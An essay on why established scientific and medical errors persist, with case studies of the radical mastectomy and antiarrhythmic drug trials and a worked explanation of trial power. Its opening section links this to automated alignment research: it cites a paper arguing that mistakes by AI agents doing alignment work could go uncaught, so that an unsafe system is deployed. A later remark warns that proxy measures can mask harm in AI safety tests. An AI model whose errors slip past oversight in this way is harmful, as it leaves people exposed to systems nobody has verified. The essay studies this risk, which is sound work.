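# Slow correction of established errors when decisive tests are costly

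## What delays the correction of an established error

Most geologists rejected continental drift for about half a century. Doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid into the 1990s, and geneticists agreed for more than thirty years that human cells hold 48 chromosomes, when they hold 46. There are two broad explanations for such delays. One is that the test that would have exposed the error was expensive, slow, dangerous or not yet possible. The other is that the test was within reach or had already been run, but consensus kept the profession from running it or accepting its result. The difference matters in practice because making tests cheaper does little for a field that ignores results, while a field that can't get results needs more than open-mindedness.

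An *established error* is a false belief or ineffective practice that most specialists in a field accept. A *decisive test* is an observation or experiment whose result most informed people on both sides would accept as settling the question. Whether a test is decisive therefore depends partly on those people, who can change their minds about it once they see the result. *Test cost* is the money, time, risk of harm, instruments, access to data and willing participants that a decisive test requires. *Consensus* is the share of a field's specialists who hold the same view, together with that view's influence on funding, publication and promotion. The *correction lag* is the time from the first serious evidence against an established error until specialists generally abandon it.

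AI researchers ask about this history because some of them plan to rely on error correction. *Alignment* means that an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, and the word also covers research toward that goal. One leading plan is to hand more and more of this research to AI agents, with each generation helping to establish that the next is safe. The agents will make mistakes, and the plan works only if someone catches the important ones, presumably in later work. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that later work will catch them. They argue that repeated testing and revision corrects mistakes well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in psychology, where they are hard to test. In alignment, a mistake could put a dangerous system into use before anyone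 notices the error.

### Four stages of delay

People who study medical research often put the delay between a finding and its use at 17 years. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, traced the figure to three estimates, each of which measured a different part of the process. One was a sum of averages from other people's studies. A lag means little unless its start and end are stated, and even then a single total doesn't show how long each stage took.

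A correction lag, in the sense used here, starts when someone produces a serious reason to think a treatment fails. According to one of the studies that Morris and colleagues reviewed, doctors gave the drug lidocaine to heart attack patients as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. Those 25 years don't count as a correction lag, because a lack of evidence for a treatment is not yet evidence against it.

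Once an error is established, the delay in correcting it has four parts: the time until a decisive test is possible, until someone runs it, until specialists accept the result, and until practice changes. Some errors pass through one of these stages almost at once but remain in another for decades.

Astronomers could not confirm one prediction of Copernicus's theory until the 1830s, nearly three centuries after he published it. If the Earth circles the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Nobody in the sixteenth century could see such a shift, and Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the time, counted this against Copernicus. Even for the nearest star, the shift is only about the angle that a two-centimetre coin makes at five kilometres. By the time astronomers measured it, they had long since accepted on other grounds that the Earth moves, so a field can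 sometimes correct an error without the test that people once demanded.

A test can also be possible for years before anyone runs it. National guidelines recommended tight thigh-length stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs of stroke patients, although hardly anyone had tested them on such patients. A trial with about 2,500 patients did so in 2009. Clots formed in 10% of the patients with stockings and 10.5% of those without, while 5% of the stocking group suffered adverse events, against 1% of the others. The trial needed no new technology. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) gives it as an example of a *medical reversal*, meaning a trial finding that an established practice is no better than what it replaced, or than doing less.

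After a test is run, specialists still have to believe the result. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the aether, the medium that physicists thought carried light, and found none. Physicists adjusted the theory to fit, and began to abandon it only after Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues present the aether as an example of a whole field judging badly. That seems a little harsh for the years after 1887, since a null result rarely shows which assumption is wrong, and nobody yet had a better theory.

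*Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) argues that whether useless treatments are dropped has depended on social values, culture and political influence as well as on evidence, and that defenders of an entrenched practice may misinterpret or distort the evidence. However, *Surgical implementation gap*, which draws on interviews and hospital records from England, suggests that surgeons and their professional bodies do take account of trials. When they declined to follow one, they often had plausible reasons in the rest of the evidence. Slow acceptance therefore does not prove stubbornness, and each case has to be examined separately.

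Changing what people do can be the slowest part of correcting an error. In *The slow de‐implementation of non‐evidence‐based treatments in low back pain hospital care*, Coenen, de Wind and colleagues (2022) used Dutch hospital records from 1991 to 2018 to track five back-pain treatments that reviews or guidelines had advised against. They counted a treatment as abandoned once its use had fallen by 84%, which leaves out the slowest sixth of doctors. After the first review or guideline against it, surgery to remove disc material for a narrowed spinal canal took 17 years to reach that point, bed rest for ordinary back pain took 18 and spinal fusion took 19. Bed rest for a slipped disc had not reached it when the records ended. Spinal fusion and invasive pain treatment became more common before they declined.

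The cost of a test delays correction mainly before the result is known, while consensus delays it mainly afterwards. The two are not independent, because consensus also affects whether a funder will pay for a test and whether anyone will volunteer for it. Researchers can vary them separately in formal models of scientific communities, but can seldom separate them in historical cases.

### What a test can cost

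The obvious cost of a decisive trial is money. Collins, Bowman and colleagues (2020) report in *The Magic of Randomization versus the Myth of Real-World Evidence* that contract research companies, which run trials for drug makers, took in about $2 billion a year in the early 1990s and $40 billion in 2019. They blame much of the expense on rules that add paperwork without making trials safer or more reliable. They also suspect that the expense has pushed drug makers away from common diseases, where detecting a modest benefit takes a huge trial, and towards rarer ones, where a small trial could detect a larger effect.

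Waiting time is harder to reduce with money. To find out whether yearly mammograms from about age 40 prevent deaths from breast cancer, researchers enrolled 160,921 women and followed them for an average of 10.7 years. With more money they could have enrolled more women, but they would still have had to wait years to see who died of breast cancer.

The risk of harm can rule out a test altogether, or make doctors reluctant to begin one. When a pregnant woman's waters broke a few weeks early, guidelines favoured delivering the baby at once because of the risk of infection. Testing that advice meant asking more than 900 women to wait and accept that risk. Infection was about as rare among their babies as among those delivered immediately (3% against 2%, a difference well within chance), and fewer of them had trouble breathing. The difficulty is worse with an advanced AI system because, as Bowkis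 and colleagues point out, nobody can safely place one where it could do serious damage and watch whether it does.

Instruments held up the measurement of the stars for centuries, and no amount of goodwill among astronomers would have helped.

Sometimes the test has already been done, and the delay comes from getting access to the results. The Cochrane Collaboration, a network that reviews medical evidence, wanted the full trial reports on the influenza drug Tamiflu. Cohen (2013) reported in *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials* that Roche, the manufacturer, offered access to its 74 trials more than three years after the first request. The reviewers wrote in *Tamiflu, Relenza, and influenza* (Dryad, 2014) that getting the complete set of reports for Tamiflu and a rival drug, Relenza, took nearly four years. The set contained 107 reports and around 150,000 pages.

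Finally, a trial needs participants, and consensus in favour of a treatment can make them harder to recruit. In the 1990s many American hospitals treated breast cancer with chemotherapy strong enough to destroy the bone marrow, then restored the marrow with the patient's own cells. Researchers expected to enrol about 1,000 women in two trials within three years, but it took seven, according to Testing Treatments' *Bone marrow transplantation*. A woman who believed in the treatment, and whose doctor did too, had little reason to let chance decide whether she got it. More than 90% of the women who had it between 1989 and 1993 did so outside any trial, according to the ethics review *Ethical issues in autologous stem cell transplantation (ASCT) in advanced breast cancer*. A patient advocate wrote in *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised* that more than 20,000 American women had undergone it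 by the end of the decade, and that many died because of it. In 2004 a systematic review found no convincing case for it as a general treatment for breast cancer.

### Why trials need so many patients

Doctors cannot judge a treatment simply by looking at how their patients do, because they choose who gets it. Collins and colleagues describe an analysis of the entire Danish population in which people who took statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, were 15% less likely to die of cancer than people who did not. Randomised trials that together included more than 10,000 cancer cases found no effect on cancer. The Danish statin users also died of heart disease about a quarter more often than non-users, although trials had firmly established that statins prevent such deaths. Doctors had been prescribing the drugs to people whose hearts were already at risk, and statistical adjustment did not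 fully correct for this.

A *randomised trial* avoids the problem by assigning patients to treatments by chance. The groups then differ only by luck in their risk factors, including those nobody has thought of, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the treatment.

Some effects are so large that people can recognise them without randomised trials. *Trials: the next 50 years* notes that this was true of penicillin's benefits and the main dangers of tobacco. So if serious doubt about a treatment's effect on survival has lasted, the effect is probably moderate, small or nil. Long-lived errors in medicine therefore tend to involve questions that casual observation can't settle and that require large trials.

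How large a trial must be depends on its intended *power*, the probability that it will detect an error or effect that is really there. Researchers conventionally plan for 80% power at 5% significance. At 80% power, one trial in five will miss the effect of a treatment that works as well as hoped. The 5% significance level means that if the treatment does nothing, luck alone will produce a "significant" difference in 5% of trials.

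Suppose that 10% of patients die under the usual care and a new treatment would bring this down to 8%. The number of patients needed in each arm of the trial is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. The 1.96 is how many standard errors wide a difference must be to count as significant at 5%, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that lets 80% of trials clear that bar. The square brackets hold the scatter that chance produces in the results. With 10% and 8% this gives 7.84 × 0.1636 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 patients per arm.

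If care improves so that only 5% of patients die, and the next new treatment would lower this to 4%, that treatment still prevents one death in five. But each arm now needs 7.84 × 0.0859 ÷ 0.0001, or about 6,700 patients. Halving the death rates roughly halves the scatter, but it also halves the gap between the arms, and the formula squares the gap. Both trials need roughly 600 deaths, which takes twice as many patients when deaths are half as common. As medicine improves, finding out which of its remaining practices are useless therefore takes larger and more expensive trials.

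The size of the hoped-for effect matters even more. *The Precision Resuscitation With Crystalloids in Sepsis (PRECISE) Trial* reports that its comparison of fluids for patients with severe infections would need 748 patients per arm to detect a fall in deaths from 6% to 3%, and 1,863 per arm to detect a fall from 6% to 4%.

Researchers who find midway through a trial that they need many more patients may have to settle for detecting only a larger effect. *Early computed tomography coronary angiography in patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome* reports a British trial of early heart scans. The team had expected about 20% of patients to die or have another heart attack within a year, and planned to recruit 2,424 patients to detect a reduction of a quarter. The actual rate was 6.8%. By the formula above, adjusted to the original plan's 90% power, detecting that reduction would have required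 about 8,100 patients. With recruitment already slow, the team settled for 1,735 patients and 80% power, which was enough to detect a halving of the risk but not a much smaller reduction.

Small trials mislead because readers take "no significant difference" to mean "no difference". Sackett (2004), in *Large, Simple Trials*, gives the example of a treatment that cuts women's risk of death from 10% to 7.5%. At his strict standard of proof, a trial of 500 such women would be more than 90% likely to miss the benefit. Even very large trials can be inconclusive. In the mammography trial, the screened women had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, but the margin of error ran from 34% fewer to 4% more. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count this as a reversal of the advice to screen women in their forties. The trial failed to establish a benefit, but it did not rule out a substantial one.

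Researchers usually avoid the expense by using a *proxy measure*, something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome of interest. In medicine this is called a *surrogate endpoint*. Examples are blood pressure in place of strokes and tumour size in place of survival. Proxies change sooner than the real outcome and cost less to record. Between 17% and 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition, according to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*. Blood pressure is a reliable proxy, but some others are not. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* describes a well-run trial in which rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, lowered blood glucose. European regulators later took the drug off the market because of its risks to the heart. For bowel cancer that had spread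 to the liver, some doctors delivered chemotherapy straight into the liver's artery, which shrank tumours more than an ordinary drip did. But when a trial with 290 patients measured survival, the median was 14.7 months with the arterial treatment and 14.8 months with the drip.

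## Radical mastectomy, 1890s to 1980s

For most of the twentieth century, surgeons usually treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscle beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. William Halsted of the Johns Hopkins Hospital devised this operation, the radical mastectomy. No one has since shown that women who had it lived longer than women who had much smaller operations. Danish doctors began a randomised trial of an even larger version in 1951, but American surgeons did not begin a trial of Halsted's operation until 1971.

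### Halsted's operation and the theory behind it

Halsted began performing radical mastectomies at Johns Hopkins in 1889. He published the results in 1894 in *The results of operations for the cure of cancer of the breast*, which covers operations from June 1889 onwards. Offord's *A Radical Intervention, 1894* describes a patient on his operating table on 28 May 1889. Histories disagree about when he first performed the operation. Portillo's *1882* (2023) gives 1882, CancerQuest's *The First Mastectomy* gives 1890, and Akerlof and Michaillat's *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (2018) gives 1892. The 1889 operations rule out the last two dates.

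The operation took several hours and removed 40 to 50 lymph nodes, according to Wentworth's *Who is Bernie Fisher*. It left a wound so large that surgeons brought the woman back a few days later to cover it with skin from her leg. Without the nodes, many women's arms swelled. The loss of chest muscle also made the arm hard to move, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Bernard Fisher, M.D., (Part 1 of 2)*.

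Surgeons accepted this damage because they believed that a breast tumour stays local at first, then spreads to the nearest lymph nodes, which trap cancer cells like filters, and reaches the rest of the body only late. On this theory, the most extensive operation, done as early as possible, should give the best chance of a cure. George Crile, a surgeon at the Cleveland Clinic, summed up the traditional view this way in *Cancer of the Breast* (Crile, 1956), although he had come to doubt it. The theory was reasonable in Halsted's day, when doctors had little else to offer.

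The rationale for radical mastectomy was hard to refute by watching patients. When a cancer came back after the operation, a surgeon could conclude that he had removed too little. After the Second World War, some surgeons began removing nodes behind the breastbone and above the collarbone as well. Halsted had given up removing the collarbone nodes because it did not help patients live longer, according to *Surgery for Breast Cancer*, a 1981 case study for the US Office of Technology Assessment.

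### The evidence before 1971

The first serious evidence against the operation came from Edinburgh in 1948. Robert McWhirter compared three successive five-year periods in a region of more than a million people. In the first period, most operable patients had a radical mastectomy. In the second, most had a radical mastectomy followed by radiotherapy. In the third, most had radiotherapy after a *simple mastectomy*, which removes the breast but leaves the muscles and nodes. According to Crile, five- and ten-year survival rose by more than 10% after the switch to the smaller operation.

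McWhirter grouped patients by the main treatment in use at the time, whatever treatment each woman received, so surgeons could not improve the simple operation's results by reserving it for the healthiest women. But women in the last period of the study may have gone to their doctors earlier, or done better for some other reason. A colleague who reviewed the material found little wrong with the records but still disagreed with McWhirter's conclusions.

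In London, Geoffrey Keynes treated many women around 1930 by cutting out the tumour or implanting radium, while other surgeons at the same hospital did radical mastectomies. Researchers who reviewed the records in 1953 found that Keynes's patients had lived longer.

A randomised trial was already under way in Copenhagen. Doctors there assigned 666 women to treatments between 1951 and 1957, as Johansen, Kaae and colleagues describe in *Extended radical mastectomy versus simple mastectomy followed by radiotherapy*. Women with even case numbers were assigned an operation larger than Halsted's, and women with odd numbers a simple mastectomy and radiotherapy. Doctors then excluded 241 women, mostly because their cancer was too advanced or they were too ill, which left 425. Survival did not differ between the groups, even after fifty years. A year after surgery, 12% of the women assigned to the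 larger operation had swollen arms, compared with 4% of the others. Denmark recommended simple mastectomy with radiotherapy from the early results until 1977.

American surgeons could still find reasons to set the Danish trial aside. It had not tested Halsted's own operation. Every woman in the simple mastectomy group was also meant to have radiotherapy, which might have killed cancer in the nodes that surgeons left behind, so the result did not show that those nodes could safely be left untreated.

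In 1961 Crile published a comparison of simple and radical mastectomies at the Cleveland Clinic. From January 1955 he had done mainly simple mastectomies, usually without radiotherapy, while his colleagues continued to do radical ones. *Surgery for Breast Cancer* gives the five-year survival rates for early cancers as 82% after a simple mastectomy alone and 71% after a radical one.

Crile (1971), in *Treatment of cancer of the breast*, conceded that his patients were too few to be of great statistical significance, and that small or non-invasive cancers were more common among those who had simple operations. When he compared only invasive tumours of similar size in women whose nodes seemed free of cancer, 85% of 116 women survived five years after a simple mastectomy, against 70% of 60 women after a radical or modified radical one. He still would not claim that the smaller operation was better.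 He also judged the nodes differently in the two groups. A pathologist examined them after a radical operation, but after a simple mastectomy they counted as free of cancer if doctors felt nothing suspicious there for at least five years, so a woman's inclusion in the comparison depended partly on how she fared after treatment.

None of this had much effect on American practice at first. According to Barron Lerner's *The Breast Cancer Wars*, which Akerlof and Michaillat cite, surgeons still used the radical mastectomy in 86% of surgical treatments for breast cancer in 1968. That figure may include the *modified* radical mastectomy, which spares the main chest muscle. When the American College of Surgeons reviewed 15,132 cases diagnosed in 1972, it found that surgeons had used Halsted's operation in 45% and the modified one in 26%.

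### Why a trial was hard to start

A trial needed surgeons who would assign operations at random, and many thought this unethical. They had been trained to believe that radical surgery saved lives, which implied that a trial would condemn some women to die for an experiment. Akerlof and Michaillat report that the editor of the American Cancer Society's journal called such a trial "scientific Russian roulette". The Atlantic's *Bernard Fisher's Battle Against the Radical Mastectomy* (2013) reports that some surgeons accused colleagues who favoured smaller operations of potentially "murdering" their patients.

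The objection to randomising patients holds only if the surgeon is right that the bigger operation is better. If nobody knows which is better, a patient loses nothing on average by being randomised. In 1977, Crile pointed out in *Developments in the treatment of cancer of the breast* that the National Cancer Institute could not have authorised a trial of still smaller surgery if there had been any evidence that survival would be worse. The consent form told patients that there was no conclusive information about which treatment worked best. So even people who found the early studies too weak to justify abandoning the bigger operation could use them to justify a trial.

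Consensus also created practical obstacles to a trial. In some American hospitals, surgeons who did a simple mastectomy had to justify it or risk losing their right to operate there, so joining a trial could endanger a career. Surgeons also commonly took a sample of the lump and removed the breast under the same anaesthetic, so the woman did not know beforehand whether she had cancer and nobody had a chance to ask her about joining a study. Wentworth explains in *Immovable objects and unstoppable forces* that recruitment became easier once women began to insist on time between the biopsy and the operation. The Copenhagen doctors had avoided the problem by not telling patients about the random allocation, an omission that was routine at the time.

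Conviction against radical mastectomy also hindered testing. At the Cleveland Clinic, Crile's comparison ended because his colleagues lost faith in the radical operation within three years and switched mainly to simple mastectomy. Testing Treatments' *Mutilating surgery* attributes the long wait for good evidence to doctors who believed firmly in one approach or the other and to patients who demanded a particular one.

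### The American trials

Bernard Fisher, a surgeon at the University of Pittsburgh, led the network of hospitals that finally ran the test. Its trial, known as B-04, began enrolling patients in the summer of 1971. The 1,079 women whose armpit nodes felt normal were randomly assigned to radical mastectomy, removal of the breast followed by radiotherapy, or removal of the breast alone. Surgeons removed the nodes of women in the third group later if cancer appeared there. Another 586 women, whose nodes felt cancerous, had either a radical mastectomy or removal of the breast with radiotherapy.

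B-04 was a sharper test of Halsted's theory than the Danish trial because some women had neither radiotherapy nor immediate node removal. Among women whose nodes felt normal but were removed anyway, about 40% had cancer in them, according to Wiki Journal Club's *NSABP B-04*. Because the women were assigned to groups at random, a similar share of those who kept their nodes must also have had cancer in them. If Halsted's theory were right, many of these women should have died because they did not have the bigger operation.

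Women who had less extensive surgery did not die noticeably more often than those who had radical mastectomies. *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial* (Fisher et al., 2002) reported that the death rate among women who had only the breast removed was 1.03 times that of the radical group (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.23). With radiotherapy added, the ratio was 1.08 (0.91 to 1.28). Among women whose nodes had felt cancerous at the start, it was 1.06 (0.89 to 1.27). All three ratios are slightly above 1, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not exclude differences of a few percentage points, so a small benefit from Halsted's operation remains possible.

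When Fisher announced early trial results in the autumn of 1974, a committee of the American Cancer Society warned women not to be "misled" into "lesser, unproven surgeries", Wentworth reports. The committee had some reason for caution, because no patient had been in the trial for much more than three years. The results appeared in a journal in 1977, and in 1979 an expert panel at the National Institutes of Health dropped the radical mastectomy from its recommendations.

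Fisher said in 1985 that B-04's results had made his group feel more secure about trying *lumpectomy*, which removes only the tumour and a little tissue around it. The lumpectomy trial, B-06, began in 1976. Its analysis covers 1,851 women randomly assigned to removal of the whole breast, lumpectomy alone, or lumpectomy with radiotherapy. According to Crile's description of the plan, surgeons removed armpit nodes in every group, so B-06 tested only how much of the breast had to be removed.

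Some surgeons expected lumpectomy to greatly reduce survival. Jerome Urban, a prominent New York surgeon, told a patient on television in 1973 that it meant a 40% chance of living ten years instead of 75%. Fisher and colleagues reported similar death rates in *Twenty-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing total mastectomy, lumpectomy* (2002). The death rate after lumpectomy alone was 1.05 times the rate after total mastectomy (0.90 to 1.23), and the rate after lumpectomy with radiotherapy was 0.97 times as high (0.83 to 1.14). Radiotherapy did reduce recurrence in the treated breast, from 39.2% of women after lumpectomy alone to 14.3% of those who also had radiotherapy.

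When Fisher first published B-06 in 1985, women had been in the trial for an average of only 39 months, and critics wanted to wait ten to twenty years. Their concern was reasonable because nearly a third of the adverse events among women with normal-feeling nodes in B-04 came after the fifth year, according to the figures in Zepf's *Tips from Other Journals*. In *A Conversation with Dr. Bernard Fisher*, Fisher recalled that many people accepted the lumpectomy results only after other studies had confirmed them. In 1994 the press reported that a surgeon in Fisher's research had falsified data on 99 cases. Fisher's group repeated the analysis without those cases and reached the same conclusions.

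### How good the early evidence was

Akerlof and Michaillat use the case to illustrate a model of how false beliefs persist. They present the surgeons as resisting evidence that the operation was not very effective, but Crile's evidence was weaker than this suggests. Among women he considered comparable, survival was 15 percentage points higher with the smaller operation. Randomised groups in B-04 showed no such advantage, so the choice of patients probably distorted his figures, as he had feared.

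Defenders of radical surgery cited similar figures. In one study, 70% of women lived ten years after a radical mastectomy and 39% after a simple one. But the women who had radical mastectomies came from New York, while the others had been treated much earlier by a surgeon in Detroit, when cancers were much larger. Comparisons like these could favour either operation by a wide margin. Surgeons had good reason to distrust them all, but it was harder to justify distrusting them while also opposing a trial.

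That position became harder to defend as European trials accumulated. Crile listed five randomised comparisons of simple and radical mastectomy by 1977, with between 195 and 425 women each, and none found that the radical operation improved survival. These trials were small. If about half of the patients survive, a trial the size of Copenhagen's has 80% power to detect only a difference of about 14 percentage points or more. B-04 was only somewhat better, at about 10 points for the women with normal-feeling nodes. It probably persuaded more American surgeons because it tested the operation they used, left some nodes untreated, and took place largely in the United States.

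It also had a better theory behind it. The Lasker Foundation's *Fisher, Bernard* describes laboratory work from the late 1950s and the 1960s in which Fisher showed that lymph nodes do not stop cancer cells, which pass through them into the bloodstream. If cells have often spread before anyone finds the lump, the size of the operation should make little difference to survival. This explained why such different operations had produced such similar results. The idea of early spread was not entirely new, since in 1956 Crile had cited a Swedish study that found cancer cells in the veins draining 59% of 107 operable tumours of the breast and other organs. But Crile also believed that healthy nodes helped the body resist cancer and that removing them might do harm. Randomised trials failed to show this, as he accepted in 1977, so they corrected a leading critic of the operation as well as its defenders.

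The correction lag in the United States was a little over thirty years, counting from McWhirter's results in 1948. Doctors could run a randomised trial by 1951 at the latest, so the lack of a suitable method explains at most three of those years. Another twenty years passed before American surgeons ran one. Acceptance took roughly five more years, from the announcement in 1974 to the expert panel in 1979.

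In surveys of New Jersey surgeons reported in *Surgery for Breast Cancer*, the share who preferred the radical mastectomy fell from 83% in 1971 to 37% in 1977 and an estimated 15% in about 1981. Most of those who gave it up switched to the modified radical mastectomy, which 60% preferred by 1977. This operation spared the main chest muscle but still removed the armpit nodes, and few trials had tested it.

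## Drugs against irregular heartbeat after a heart attack

A surgeon performing a radical mastectomy had to wait years to learn whether the patient would survive. Cardiologists treating irregular heartbeats in the 1980s got feedback much sooner, because a portable recorder accurately showed within a day or so whether a drug had steadied the heartbeat. But in 1989 a randomised trial found that two of the drugs steadied the heartbeat and yet made patients about two and a half times as likely to die.

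### The case for the drugs

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats, which begin in the heart's main pumping chambers before the next normal beat is due. Several studies had found that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die, regardless of how well their hearts pumped. Many of these deaths happened suddenly, when the chambers fell into a very fast or chaotic rhythm and stopped pumping blood. Drugs called class I antiarrhythmics suppress the extra beats by dampening electrical signals in the heart muscle, so cardiologists expected them to prevent sudden deaths.

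Extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them. But the conclusion needs two further assumptions, one of which is that extra beats help to cause the fatal rhythm. They could instead be a sign of damaged heart muscle, and the damage could kill the patient even if a drug suppressed the beats.

The other assumption is that the drug does not kill people in some different way. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, explains that an antiarrhythmic drug can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make one more likely when the heart runs short of blood. Cardiologists already knew that the drugs could make an irregular heartbeat worse. Of the 65 who answered the survey in *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985), 98% had seen this happen in their own patients. Presumably they thought the benefit was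 larger than the harm, but no trial had been big enough to tell.

### Use of the drugs and the objection to a placebo

Flecainide went on sale in the United States in 1986 and encainide in 1987. By early 1989 they together held a fifth of the market (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997, *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*). Their manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the drugs. The Food and Drug Administration had approved them for life-threatening rhythms and, when the doctor thought the benefit worth the risk, for milder ones that caused symptoms. Maloney reports that doctors also used them widely for harmless extra beats, and that advertisements in medical journals played down the danger.

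Cardiologists were less united on this treatment than American surgeons had been on radical mastectomy. In a national survey, 252 cardiologists replied, a quarter of those asked. About half of them gave antiarrhythmic drugs to heart attack patients with extra beats and few or no symptoms, but the most common first choice was a beta-blocker, which is a different type of drug. In Italy, Fausto Avanzini found that only 11.9% of heart attack patients in 1984 and 1985 left hospital with a prescription for the main antiarrhythmic drugs.

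Even so, some cardiologists objected strongly when the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute proposed a trial with a placebo group. According to *Assumptions and the CAST trial*, a later account by the hospital group CHI Health, prominent members of the profession said it would be malpractice to withhold the drugs from heart attack patients with frequent extra beats. Like the surgeons who opposed a trial of smaller operations, they assumed that the treatment helped patients, which the trial was meant to test.

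### The trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987 and planned to randomise 4,400, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The patients had survived a heart attack six days to two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, but few or no symptoms.

Before randomisation, every patient took encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, in a run-in phase where everyone knew it was a real drug. According to the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients could continue only if they tolerated the drug and it removed at least 80% of their single extra beats and 90% of the short bursts of them. Researchers then randomly assigned these patients to continue with a drug or switch to a placebo. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered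 the run-in and 1,727 had been randomised, 1,455 of them to compare encainide or flecainide with placebo and 272 to compare moricizine with placebo.

The drugs had already suppressed these patients' extra beats during the run-in, so the trial tested the theory under the conditions most favorable to it. If patients on the drugs did no better, a failure to suppress extra beats could not be the reason.

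On 11 April 1989, the trial's safety board reviewed the deaths. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) recorded that 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide (7.7%) had died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%), a relative risk of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from irregular heartbeat and non-fatal cardiac arrests totalled 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs that month. According to DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, they had by then seen only 15% of the events they had planned for.

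NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that, in the fuller analysis, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Irregular heartbeat killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems, mostly new heart attacks and heart failure, killed 17 and 5, respectively. Fainting, heart failure and nonfatal heart attacks were no more common on the drugs, so a doctor watching for nonfatal warning signs would have seen nothing unusual. The investigators could not explain how the drugs had killed people. They also could not tell whether suppressing extra beats does any good by itself, since the drugs' harm could have hidden a small benefit.

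Moricizine had shown no clear harm, so the investigators continued with it in a second trial, CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they now recruited people with weaker hearts and more recent heart attacks, who were more likely to have dangerous rhythms and so had more to gain. They also added a placebo to the early run-in. In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it. The investigators stopped the trial in August 1991. Among patients who went on to long-term treatment, the difference was small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports that 49 of these patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of an irregular heartbeat.

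The first trial could not have detected early deaths like these, because everyone in its run-in took a drug. If encainide or flecainide also killed some patients in their first weeks, the published figures understate the harm. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports that 3.9% of the placebo patients died within a year, a lower rate than in earlier studies of heart attack survivors. The rate may be lower partly because the run-in had already removed people who did badly on the drugs.

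### How the proxy measure hid the harm

Drug companies already had records of more than 3,000 patients who had taken encainide or flecainide, but *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that those records gave no indication of the danger. CAST revealed it with only about 730 patients on the drugs because it compared them with a similar number on placebo. By the sample-size formula given earlier, even about 370 patients per arm would have given 80% power to detect a difference between 3.5% and 8.3%.

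A doctor in ordinary practice had little chance of noticing the extra deaths. Among 40 such patients, about three would die within ten months on the drugs, compared with one or two without them. Doctors also feared sudden death in these patients, so each death looked as if the disease had caused it despite the treatment.

Meanwhile, almost every recording showed fewer extra beats, an easily measured proxy for survival, so the treatment appeared to be working. A doctor could collect hundreds of such successes and grow more confident with each, although none was evidence about survival. That confidence made a large trial seem unnecessary and a placebo seem cruel. Without the recordings, cardiologists would have had to admit that they did not know whether the drugs helped. An easily measured proxy can therefore preserve an error for longer than having no measure at all, which is also a worry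 about proxy measures in AI safety tests.

The proxy also influenced which drugs researchers studied. In the late 1970s John Hampton's group in Nottingham found that beta-blockers had little or no effect on irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and lost interest in the drugs. Other researchers later showed that beta-blockers save lives. Hampton's group turned to lorcainide, a class IC drug like encainide and flecainide, which suppressed extra beats well.

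### The lorcainide trial

In 2015, Hampton told the story in the James Lind Library, an online history of how people have tested treatments. His group began the trial in 1980. The accepted practice was to show that a drug suppressed irregular heartbeats before testing whether it saved lives. The group judged that about 100 patients would be enough to test whether the drug suppressed irregular heartbeats. They randomly assigned 95 people to lorcainide or a placebo within an hour of admission and treated them for up to six weeks.

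Lorcainide reduced serious irregular heartbeats, as the researchers had hoped. But nine of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. If the drug had no effect on survival, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 2% of the time.

The researchers attributed the difference in deaths to chance. About 10% of all the patients had died, roughly as they expected, and the causes of death showed no pattern. They had also seen many small trials give odd results. And they were following a rule, still good practice today, that a difference in an outcome they had not planned to study is only a hypothesis for another trial to test. The rule is sound because anyone who checks enough outcomes will find a striking difference somewhere. But it protects patients only if someone runs the other trial, and nobody did for lorcainide.

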